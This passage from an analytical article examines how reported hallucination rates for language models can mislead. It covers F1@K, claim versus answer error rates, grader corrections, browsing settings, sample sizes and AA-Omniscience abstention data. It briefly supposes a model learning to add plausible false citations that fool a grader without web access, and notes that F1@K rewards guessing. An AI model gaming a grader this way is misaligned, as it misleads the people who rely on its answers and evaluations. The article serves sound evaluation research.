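| F1@10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The newer model has better precision, but the older one has a much higher F1@64 because it gives 26 more true facts. If the reader wants only ten facts, the newer model scores higher. Jerry Wei and colleagues set *K* to 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of claims in the answers they collected, but both values are too high for a reader who wants a two-sentence reply.

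F1@K also encourages guessing. While an answer has fewer than *K* true claims, F1@K equals 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. For the older model above, that threshold is 35%. If it added ten more claims and only four were true, its F1@64 would rise from 0.69 to 0.70 even though its precision would fall from 90% to 80%. Once the answer has *K* true claims, adding another raises the expected score only if its chance of being true exceeds the answer's current precision.

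A developer that reports F1@K should therefore also publish the average numbers of true and false claims per answer, so that readers can weigh extra facts against extra errors for themselves.

### From false claims to faulty answers

If each of the *n* claims in an answer has the same probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, then

Probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

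With a 5% error rate per claim, 23% of five-claim answers and 64% of twenty-claim answers contain an error. A model that cut its answers from twenty claims to five would therefore give 65% fewer faulty answers, even though its claims were no more reliable.

Errors are rarely independent. They tend to cluster in answers about obscure subjects, and one mistake can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often supported a wrong answer with further false claims. The models could identify many of these claims as false when asked about them separately.

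For a given rate of false claims, fewer answers contain an error when the false claims cluster in the same answers. Suppose that every answer has ten claims and 10% of all claims are false. If errors were independent, 65% of answers would contain at least one false claim. If all the false claims were in the same tenth of the answers, only 10% of answers would contain any. If each answer had one false claim, every answer would be faulty.

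Clustering also means that the two rates can improve by very different amounts when length stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the ten-claim answers are about familiar subjects, with 2% of claims false, and 20% are about obscure subjects, with 42% false:

| | False claims | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 35% |
| Newer model, error rate halved on obscure subjects | 5.8% | 33% |
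| Newer model, error rate halved on familiar subjects | 9.2% | 28% |

Halving the errors on obscure subjects removes 42% of the false claims but only 5% of the faulty answers, because nearly every answer on those subjects still contains a mistake. Halving the errors on familiar subjects removes only 8% of the false claims but 20% of the faulty answers.

OpenAI's August 2025 chart of ChatGPT prompts shows how far the simple formula can be from real results. OpenAI gives the number of correct claims per answer and the share of claims that are wrong, from which one can calculate the total number of claims:

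| Model | Claims per answer | Answers with an error, by the formula | Answers with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |

The reported rates are much lower partly because they include only major errors. Clustering and differences in answer length probably also contribute, but the chart does not give enough detail to separate these causes.

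Shorter answers contributed to the drop in false claims, but lower error rates per claim contributed more. By the same figures, GPT-4o made about 1.01 false claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.63. The two-part split used earlier for abstention, with the number of claims in place of the attempt rate, attributes 38% of this drop to fewer claims and 62% to a lower error rate per claim. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, false claims fell from 1.12 to 0.34 per answer, and fewer claims account for only 14% of the drop.

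o3 made the most claims per answer of the four models, which fits OpenAI's explanation that its PersonQA results came from making more claims overall, both true and false. OpenAI considered this effect minor on SimpleQA.

### Two figures for GPT-5.4

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2 on flagged prompts by 33% for claims and 18% for whole answers. Both figures are relative changes, and the announcement does not give the underlying rates or the number of claims per answer.

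The smaller figure for whole answers might suggest that GPT-5.4 wrote longer answers, which would have offset some of its gain in accuracy. But the formula produces about the same pair of figures whether answers became longer, became shorter or stayed the same length:

| False claims | Claims per answer | Answers with an error | Drop in faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 6.7% | 15 → 15 | 79% → 65% | 19% |
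| 5% → 3.35% | 31 → 31 | 80% → 65% | 18% |
| 2% → 1.34% | 10 → 12 | 18% → 15% | 18% |
| 10% → 6.7% | 24 → 20 | 92% → 75% | 18% |

Answer length does not change in the first two rows. Nearly half of the older model's answers contain two or more errors, so removing a third of the false claims often still leaves at least one in an answer. In the third row, errors are rare enough that the two rates would fall almost equally if length stayed the same. They fall by different amounts because the newer model's answers are longer.

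If errors are independent, the two figures imply that the number of claims per answer grew by at most about a quarter. With a larger increase, faulty answers would have fallen by less than 18%. This limit may not hold if errors cluster.

There is some direct evidence that GPT-5.4 writes longer answers than GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that its answers on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's 2,676. But the flagged prompts also cover other subjects, and a longer answer does not necessarily contain more claims. OpenAI could show whether GPT-5.4 makes more claims by publishing the number per answer, as it did for GPT-5.

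### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

The system card for GPT-5.2 compares three consecutive models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Marina Lyubimova's article on the card lists rates at both levels, and the response-level rates match OpenAI's results with web search. Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, adds rates without search, which also appear to be response-level.

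| Model | False claims, with search | Answers with a major error, with search | Answers with a major error, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 at both levels with search, but clearly better without it. A company could therefore have announced the same release as an improvement or a decline, depending on whether it turned search on.

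The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. With search, GPT-5.2's share of faulty answers was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

With search, the share of false claims fell by 47% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the share of faulty answers fell by 34%. When errors are this rare and answers stay the same length, the formula predicts nearly equal drops. GPT-5.2 may have made about a fifth more claims per answer, or a larger share of its remaining errors may have been major. Rounding in the small claim-level rates could explain part of the gap, but not all.

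OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2 gives slightly different numbers. It puts the share of "answers without errors" at 91.2% for GPT-5.1 and 93.9% for GPT-5.2 with search, and 87.3% and 88.0% without it. GPT-5.1's implied error rates (8.8% and 12.7%) exactly match the major-error rates in the table, so the widely quoted 30% reduction in answers with errors probably ignores minor ones. GPT-5.2's implied error rates (6.1% and 12.0%) are a little higher than in the system card. Without search, the post implies that the error rate fell by less than 6%, compared with 14% in the card.

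The relation between a model's claim-level and answer-level error rates can change from one publication to the next. In OpenAI's August chart, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of its answers. In the December figures, its claim-level rate is a quarter as high, but its answer-level rate is one and a half times as high. Longer answers alone cannot explain this, since the model would have needed to make several times as many claims per answer. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims, so the August and December rates do not belong on one trend line.

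### When the same model writes more

The calculations so far assume that an answer's length does not affect the accuracy of its claims, but experiments suggest that it does. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues varied the length of answers in controlled tests and found that longer answers had a larger share of false claims.

"How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality" tested three explanations for why accuracy declines in longer answers: early errors cause later ones, models make more mistakes after a long stretch of text, and models run out of facts they know well. The third explained most of the decline. FActScore had already found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning.

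A shorter answer can therefore improve both rates without any gain in knowledge. Suppose an older model writes sixteen claims per answer, with a 4% error rate in the first eight and 10% in the last eight. Its claim-level error rate is 7%, and if errors are independent, 69% of its answers contain a mistake. If its successor knows the same facts but stops after eight claims, the two rates drop to 4% and 28%. A developer could then report a 43% lower claim-level error rate and a 60% lower share of answers with mistakes.

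This also affects how the difference between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main was split earlier. The 38% attributed to fewer claims reflects only the drop in their number. If gpt-5-main mainly left out the claims for which GPT-4o's confidence was lowest, some of the 62% attributed to greater accuracy also comes from writing less.

Shortening a biography removes uncertain details, but brevity can also make answers less reliable. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that telling models to answer concisely made many of them more likely to accept false premises. Correcting a user's mistaken belief takes some explanation, so a model told to be brief may leave the correction out.

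### Adjusting a score for length

Some benchmarks correct for length with a regression. The tester fits a line to scores and answer lengths, which gives a slope *b*, the average number of points that go with each additional unit of length. The tester then adjusts every score to a reference length *L*₀:

Adjusted score = raw score − *b* × (*L* − *L*₀)

OpenAI uses a rule of this form for *HealthBench Professional*, a test based on conversations between physicians and a chatbot. The rule takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 above the reference length. The penalty is 1,185/500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points, for an adjusted score of 64.7. (OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values in September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration, so older reports may list different scores.)

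This score measures the general quality of health answers, and fabrication is only one part of it. Three or more physicians write and review the criteria for each conversation. A criterion can add or subtract up to ten points, and unsafe advice loses points. An answer can gain points by covering more of what a clinician needs, even if it contains no fewer false statements.

A similar rule can also reward short answers. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks scores on the original test, lists a GPT-5.6 model with a raw score of 55.6, an average answer length of 1,764 characters, and what appears to be an adjusted score of 57.0. If the reference length is again 2,000 characters, the adjustment is about 3 points per 500 characters, twice the rate on HealthBench Professional.

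The slope makes a large difference when one generation writes more than the last. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3 on HealthBench and GPT-5.4 scored 62.6, a gap of 0.7 points before any adjustment. With the slope from HealthBench Professional, the gap would be 2.6 points, and with the steeper slope it would be about 4.5. Both adjusted gaps are unofficial, but they show that an apparent tie can become a clear decline once the tester adjusts for length.

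The argument for adjusting scores for length is that a rubric gives long answers more chances to earn points. Without a penalty, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to mention everything that might be relevant. Those answers would take longer to read, and busy clinicians might miss the important advice.

The argument against adjusting for length is that answer length is part of the model's own behavior. If a newer model writes more because the extra detail is useful, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement. The slope may also be misleading if it comes from comparing different models. More capable models might happen to write longer answers, and the regression would then attribute to length some of the points that came from greater knowledge. Estimating the slope from answers of different lengths by the same model would avoid this problem.

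The raw score describes what users get from each model as it normally behaves. The adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long, which is more useful to a developer who can set the length. Publishing both scores with the average length, as in Astra's case, lets readers use whichever suits their purpose.

A length correction for rubric scores subtracts points from long answers, but a correction for fabrication would often have to favor long answers. A long answer has more chances to earn rubric points and also more chances to contain an error, so measuring the share of answers with errors already penalizes length, and subtracting points for length would penalize it again.

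Comparisons are usually better when both models write answers of the same length. A tester can ask each model for 100, 300 and 600 words on the same subjects, then count the true and false claims at each length. Plotting these counts gives each model a curve similar to a risk-coverage curve. The newer model is clearly more reliable if it makes fewer false claims and at least as many true ones at every length. For saved answers, grading only the first ten claims in each takes less work, but it favors models that start with the facts they are surest of.

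## Grading errors, test conditions and sampling noise

A published error rate is based on the answers a grader flagged, and the grader is usually another language model that makes its own mistakes. The rate also depends on the test settings and on which questions were sampled. Any of these can make an improvement look larger or smaller than it is, even when both models answer the same prompts at the same length.

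On a short-answer test, the grader gets the question, a reference answer and the model's reply, and returns a label such as "correct" or "wrong". A long answer usually has no reference, so the grader has to judge each claim from its own knowledge or a web search. Either way, it will pass some false statements because they sound plausible, and flag some true ones, perhaps because its search found nothing to support them.

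### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and *c* the share of correct answers that it clears. If the true error rate is *t*, the grader will flag

Observed rate = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

True rate = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

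Suppose a grader flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and it flags 10% of the older model's answers and 7% of the newer model's. The true error rates are (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5.9% and (0.07 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2.4%. The observed rate fell by only 30% while the true rate fell by 60%, because the grader wrongly flags about 5 in every 100 answers from either model.

The size of the fall depends heavily on *c*. This table keeps *s* at 90% and the observed rates at 10% and 7%:

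| Correct answers cleared | Older model | Newer model | Gap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.1% | 7.8% | 3.3 points | 30% |
| 96% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.5 points | 50% |
| 95% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.5 points | 60% |
| 94% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 75% |

False alarms by the grader hardly change the gap in percentage points, so the gap is safer to quote than the percentage fall when the exact false alarm rate is unknown. Missed errors don't affect the percentage fall, provided the grader misses the same share of both models' errors.

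To estimate *s* and *c*, people have to label some answers that the grader has also marked. Suppose they label 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and the test has 1,000 answers. The newer model's corrected rate of 2.4% then has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points under Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about *c*, and their rule for allocating labels would put about 90% of them on correct answers.

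When errors are rare, it may be better to have people grade a random sample without a model grader. If a model grader is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, then by Lee and colleagues' formula its corrected estimate is more precise than a human-only estimate with the same number of human labels only when the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. This is true even if the model can grade an unlimited number of answers. Many of the error rates that OpenAI publishes for individual claims are well below 6%.

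The correction can also produce impossible results. If the grader in the example marked only 92% of correct answers as correct, the newer model's corrected error rate would be negative. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the formula to 35 accuracy scores, and 30 of the corrected scores were above 100%. For 28 of those, so was the whole confidence interval. The paper therefore relies on the raw scores and treats the corrected ones as a sign that the method has failed.

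### When the grader treats two models differently

The correction assumes that *s* and *c* are the same for both models, which may not be true if the grader changed between the two tests. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 5.9%. The grader from the example flags 10% of the older model's answers. A new grader that passes 98% of correct answers instead of 95% flags 7.2% of the newer model's answers. A developer could then report a 28% improvement that came entirely from the change of grader. If the developer saved the older model's answers, it can avoid this by running the new grader on both sets.

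A single grader can also favor one model's style. Suppose the newer model writes more confidently and cites more sources, so the grader catches only 70% of its errors and accepts 97% of its correct answers. If both models have a true error rate of 5.9%, the newer model's observed rate is 6.9%. Correcting both models with the older model's *s* and *c* lowers the newer model's rate to 2.3% and increases the false improvement from 31% to 61%.

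*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as its grader, without internet access. The grader therefore could not check whether a cited source existed or had published the claim, and it accepted a false citation from a small model, Mistral-7B, because the citation was plausible. This grader would rate a newer model as more reliable if that model had learned to add plausible false citations.

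OpenAI's GPT-5 tests used o3 as a grader, so o3 graded its own answers as well as those of other models. If o3 favored its own style, the real gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking would be larger than the published one. A tester can check for this bias by having people label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, then estimating *s* and *c* separately for each model.

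Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula remains unbiased even when the models' error rates differ from those in the labeled sample. Some other correction methods give biased results if, say, half of the labeled answers are wrong but only a tenth of the test answers are. The formula does require the grader to recognize wrong answers equally well in both sets, which it might not do if a newer model's remaining errors are subtler than the ones people labeled.

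### How accurate graders are

Recent studies have found large differences between graders. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked models from five providers for a biography of the author, a researcher at Sweden's KTH, who then marked the false statements personally. Five grader models got a list of the known false facts and had to identify which ones appeared in each biography:

| Grader | Share of its flags that were right | Share of false facts it caught |
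|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro caught the same share of false facts, but GPT-5.2 raised many more false alarms. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5.2 would flag about 135 and Gemini 3 Pro about 89. Switching the grader from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro would therefore reduce the measured number of errors by about a third, even if the biographies stayed the same. Ordinary grading is also harder than this test, because the grader doesn't get a list of the falsehoods to look for.

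On HaluEval, a set of responses for testing whether a model can spot hallucinations, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* found that GPT-4.1 was right 75.2% of the time. If a grader had that accuracy on both correct and wrong answers, *s* + *c* − 1 would be about 0.5, and a true gap of 4 points between two models would be measured as about 2 points.

People also disagree about facts. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labeled 200 claims from FActScore, the set of biography prompts. They agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, while gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. The paper concludes that the model is about as good a grader as a single person. This is reasonable, but the students' disagreement also makes one person's labels a poor standard for estimating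 *s* and *c*. The correction treats the human labels as correct, so the labelers need time to look things up and a procedure for settling disagreements.

### Browsing and reasoning settings

The charts that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 show how much web access can change the share of claims that are false. They cover FActScore and two parts of LongFact, one about concepts and one about specific things such as people and places. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives the figures with web access, and a companion chart gives those without it.

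| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the rate fell by 81% to 85% on all three sets, with or without browsing, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on search. The gap in percentage points varied far more. On FActScore, it was 4.7 with browsing and 20.5 without.

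Comparing models under different browsing settings would give very different results. On FActScore, the error rate falls by only 35% from o3 with browsing to gpt-5-thinking without it (5.7% to 3.7%), but by 96% from o3 without browsing to gpt-5-thinking with it (24.2% to 1.0%).

Browsing can also change which model is ahead. On FActScore, o4-mini had a slightly lower error rate than o3 with browsing (5.1% versus 5.7%) but a much higher one without it (37.7% versus 24.2%). A small model with little stored knowledge can still look facts up. Search also reversed the order of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so the steady result for gpt-5-thinking is not a general rule.

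Testing with browsing on is closer to how many people use ChatGPT, but the model and the grader may then read the same web pages. If a popular page contains an error, the model can repeat it and the grader can mark it correct. Turning browsing off tests the model's memory, which matters in products without search. Whether the model can browse matters a great deal for citations. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports a separate test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its citations wrong, although it made up or garbled half as many as GPT-4o.

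The low rates in the charts also limit the grader's possible false alarm rate. With browsing, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini had only 0.6% of its claims flagged on the concept prompts, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of its true claims. But many of those flags could still be false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of true claims, a fall in the flagged rate from 1.1% to 0.8% would mean the real error rate had roughly halved.

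Testers also need to match reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was largest at very low settings, so the measured improvement would depend on the setting used. The results in OpenAI's launch post for Astra are "the maximum at any effort", presumably the best from several settings.

Taking the best of several results also adds bias. Suppose a model has the same true error rate at five settings, and chance typically moves each measurement by 1 percentage point (its standard error). The lowest of the five results will be about 1.2 points too low on average. When two models are compared, this bias mostly cancels out if both get the same number of tries and have similar amounts of noise.

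The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter even more. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure factual reliability, but the same mistake is possible in a factual test if the newer model gets a better search tool.

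### The revised figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI briefly lowered its published hallucination rates from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini, writing in Fortune, found the change by comparing archived copies of the launch post. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m. on September 3, 2026, had the original figures. A copy from 5:20 p.m., when the post had become widely available, had the lower ones.

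The hallucination rate was one of five metrics that changed on launch day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the two Stanford researchers who criticized the system card, told Forlini that a company can rerun its tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also objected that the card doesn't give the number of test items. OpenAI replied that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

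Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. Chen said the model version, settings, harness and grading are usually still shifting in the last days before a launch, and would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Some of OpenAI's revisions also raised the scores of two models from its competitor Anthropic on a health test.

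Late changes can have innocent causes, but they leave readers unsure how much better Astra is. Noise of a few percentage points is a serious problem when the rate being measured is 4.2%. The change raised the implied percentage improvement, although the gap between the models was similar in both versions (8.0 and 7.4 points). Both rates moved in the same direction by similar amounts (2.2 and 2.8 points), which is more likely if OpenAI changed something that affected both models, such as the grader or the set of questions. Independent random noise would often have moved them in opposite directions. OpenAI has not said what it changed.

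Without the number of test items, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how precise the published 8-point gap is. If each model answered a separate set of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 15.5 points. With 1,000 questions each, it would run from 5.6 to 10.4. Astra is still probably more reliable than Sol, since OpenAI also reports substantially fewer errors on flagged conversations and, according to TNW, the hallucination rate measured by Artificial Analysis fell from 92% to 51%.

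### How large a test has to be

If a model has an error rate *r* on *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. A rate of 1% measured on 1,000 questions therefore has an interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%.

Very small tests can show an apparent decline or recovery in reliability by chance. In Monperrus's test, which used one biography per model, GPT-5 made no factual errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none.

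To plan a test, a tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With separate questions for each model, the number of questions each one needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

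With search, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking had false-claim rates of 1.1% and 0.8%. By the formula, telling these rates apart would require 7.84 × 0.0188 / 0.003² ≈ 16,400 independent cases for each model. The number is large because the rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and halving that difference would roughly quadruple it. The response-level rates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 8.8% and 5.8%, could be told apart with about 1,200 answers from each model.

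### Why pairing helps

Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then averaging those differences. The difference is zero when both models are right or both are wrong, so the comparison is less affected by how many very easy or very hard questions the test happens to contain.

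Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both miss the same 60, the older model misses another 40, and the newer model misses a different 20. Their error rates are 10% and 8%. If the tester treats the results as separate samples, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 1.3 points and could easily be chance. In a paired analysis, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the gap is statistically significant.

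For a paired test, the formula for *n* uses *d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² in place of the expression in square brackets, where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets wrong. The number of questions needed to separate 1.1% from 0.8% then depends on how many errors the models share:

| Newer model's errors that the older model also makes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| About 1% (independent errors) | 16,400 |
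| Half | 9,600 |
| All | 2,600 |

Pairing doesn't help if the models' errors are unrelated, and it would slightly increase the number of questions needed if the models tended to fail on different ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

Individual claims in long answers are harder to pair, because two models asked for the same biography will make different claims. The tester can instead pair whole answers, for example by subtracting one model's count of false claims from the other's on each prompt.

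### Repeated runs and clustered claims

Averaging several runs reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but not from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivially easy, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third compared with a single run, and four runs cut it by half. Even an unlimited number of runs would cut it by only two thirds. After a few runs, adding new questions is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

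Some testers set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time at its normal setting might then get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time might always fail. This makes the answers more repeatable, but the score can depend more on which questions are in the test and may no longer reflect how the model behaves in normal use.

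A model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent observations, and neither are the claims within one answer, since false claims tend to cluster. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as one calculated without accounting for this grouping.

If every answer contains the same number of claims, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Distinguishing an error rate of 1.1% from one of 0.8% would then take about 46,000 claims from each model, or 4,600 answers. If errors were independent, 1,640 answers would be enough.

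A simple remedy is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole questions or answers, keeping everything that belongs to each one together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by keeping paraphrases of the same question together. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If they are half the correct size, a result reported as 5% ± 1 should be 5% ± 2.

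The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from a single model as if they came from different models. Any difference must be noise. A developer that reran its old model this way could report how much its hallucination rate varies between runs, instead of saying that most evaluations vary by a few points.

### Choosing among many metrics

A developer can measure errors per claim or per answer, with or without browsing, and at, for example, five reasoning settings, which makes 20 possible comparisons between two models. If the models were equally reliable and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant improvement for the newer model (1 − 0.975²⁰). Real comparisons overlap, which lowers the chance, but a developer that publishes only its best result can still present noise as progress.

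Metrics can also give different results because they measure different things. OpenAI's GPT-5 charts allow five comparisons between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. The two on ChatGPT traffic were made with browsing, and the other three without it.

| Measure | GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a major error, ChatGPT traffic | 20.6% → 11.6% | −44% |
| False claims, ChatGPT traffic | 12.9% → 9.6% | −26% |
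| False claims, LongFact concepts | 0.9% → 0.8% | −11% |
| False claims, LongFact objects | 1.1% → 1.3% | +18% |
| False claims, FActScore | 5.6% → 6.9% | +23% |

OpenAI published all five results. If it had chosen only one, it could have reported anything from a 44% improvement to a 23% decline. The charts give no confidence intervals, and the small LongFact changes may be due to chance.

*evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, corrects for the total number of comparisons, counting those a user might be tempted to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the comparisons by p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. With 20 comparisons and a 5% significance level, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Readers can't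 apply this correction to results they never see, so a developer should name its main metric and settings before running the test and publish the other results as well.

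## What published comparisons from 2024 to 2026 show after adjustment

Most launch announcements give too few numbers for any of these corrections, but AA-Omniscience is an exception. Artificial Analysis gave successive models the same test from November 2025 until it revised the questions in October 2026, and it publishes both an accuracy and a hallucination rate. Those two figures are enough to calculate the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers. As before, the wrong share is the AA hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy). The remainder is the abstained share, which includes a few partially correct answers. If a page gives the net score, the wrong share is accuracy minus net score. If accuracy is missing, it equals (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate).

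The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so if the wrong share falls from one model to the next, the other two combined must rise by the same amount. These are net changes, since a newer model can gain some facts and lose others.

### AA-Omniscience before the October 2026 revision

All figures in this table are from the original version of the test. The last column applies the best-case and worst-case limits described earlier.

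| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy if it had answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 39% | at least 54% | at most 7% | at most 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 5% | 56% to 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 55% to 78% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 50% to 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 57% to 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 59% to 62% |
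| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 63% to 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 67% to 76% |

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55%. The hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50%. (The net score of 33 that Jackson and colleagues list for the newer model implies nearly the same rate, 22/45 = 49%.) For every 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 1 fewer right answer, and abstained 18 more times, so almost all of the gain came from abstaining more often.

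The abstentions were well chosen, though. If Gemini 3 Pro had skipped 18 of its answers at random, it would have lost about 11 correct ones. The two-part split used earlier would attribute 11 of the 17 points to fewer errors per attempt, but the number of correct answers did not rise, so those points probably come from better choices about which questions to skip. Gemini 3.1 Pro might also be able to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor but abstain on some of them. Its range in the last column is too wide to tell.

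The previous step, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, was very different. The hallucination rate stayed at 88%, but Gemini clearly gained knowledge, since the older model could not have scored above 46% even if it had correctly answered every question it skipped. Google's own launch table for Gemini 3 Pro also shows a rise from 54.5% to 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a 91% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same generation. At 54% accuracy, that means it answered about 42% of all questions incorrectly.

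Gemini 4 Argon continued the shift seen in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, so the model gave 14 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100 questions. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least 0.36 times as much harm as a right one does good, but it is not evidence of better knowledge.

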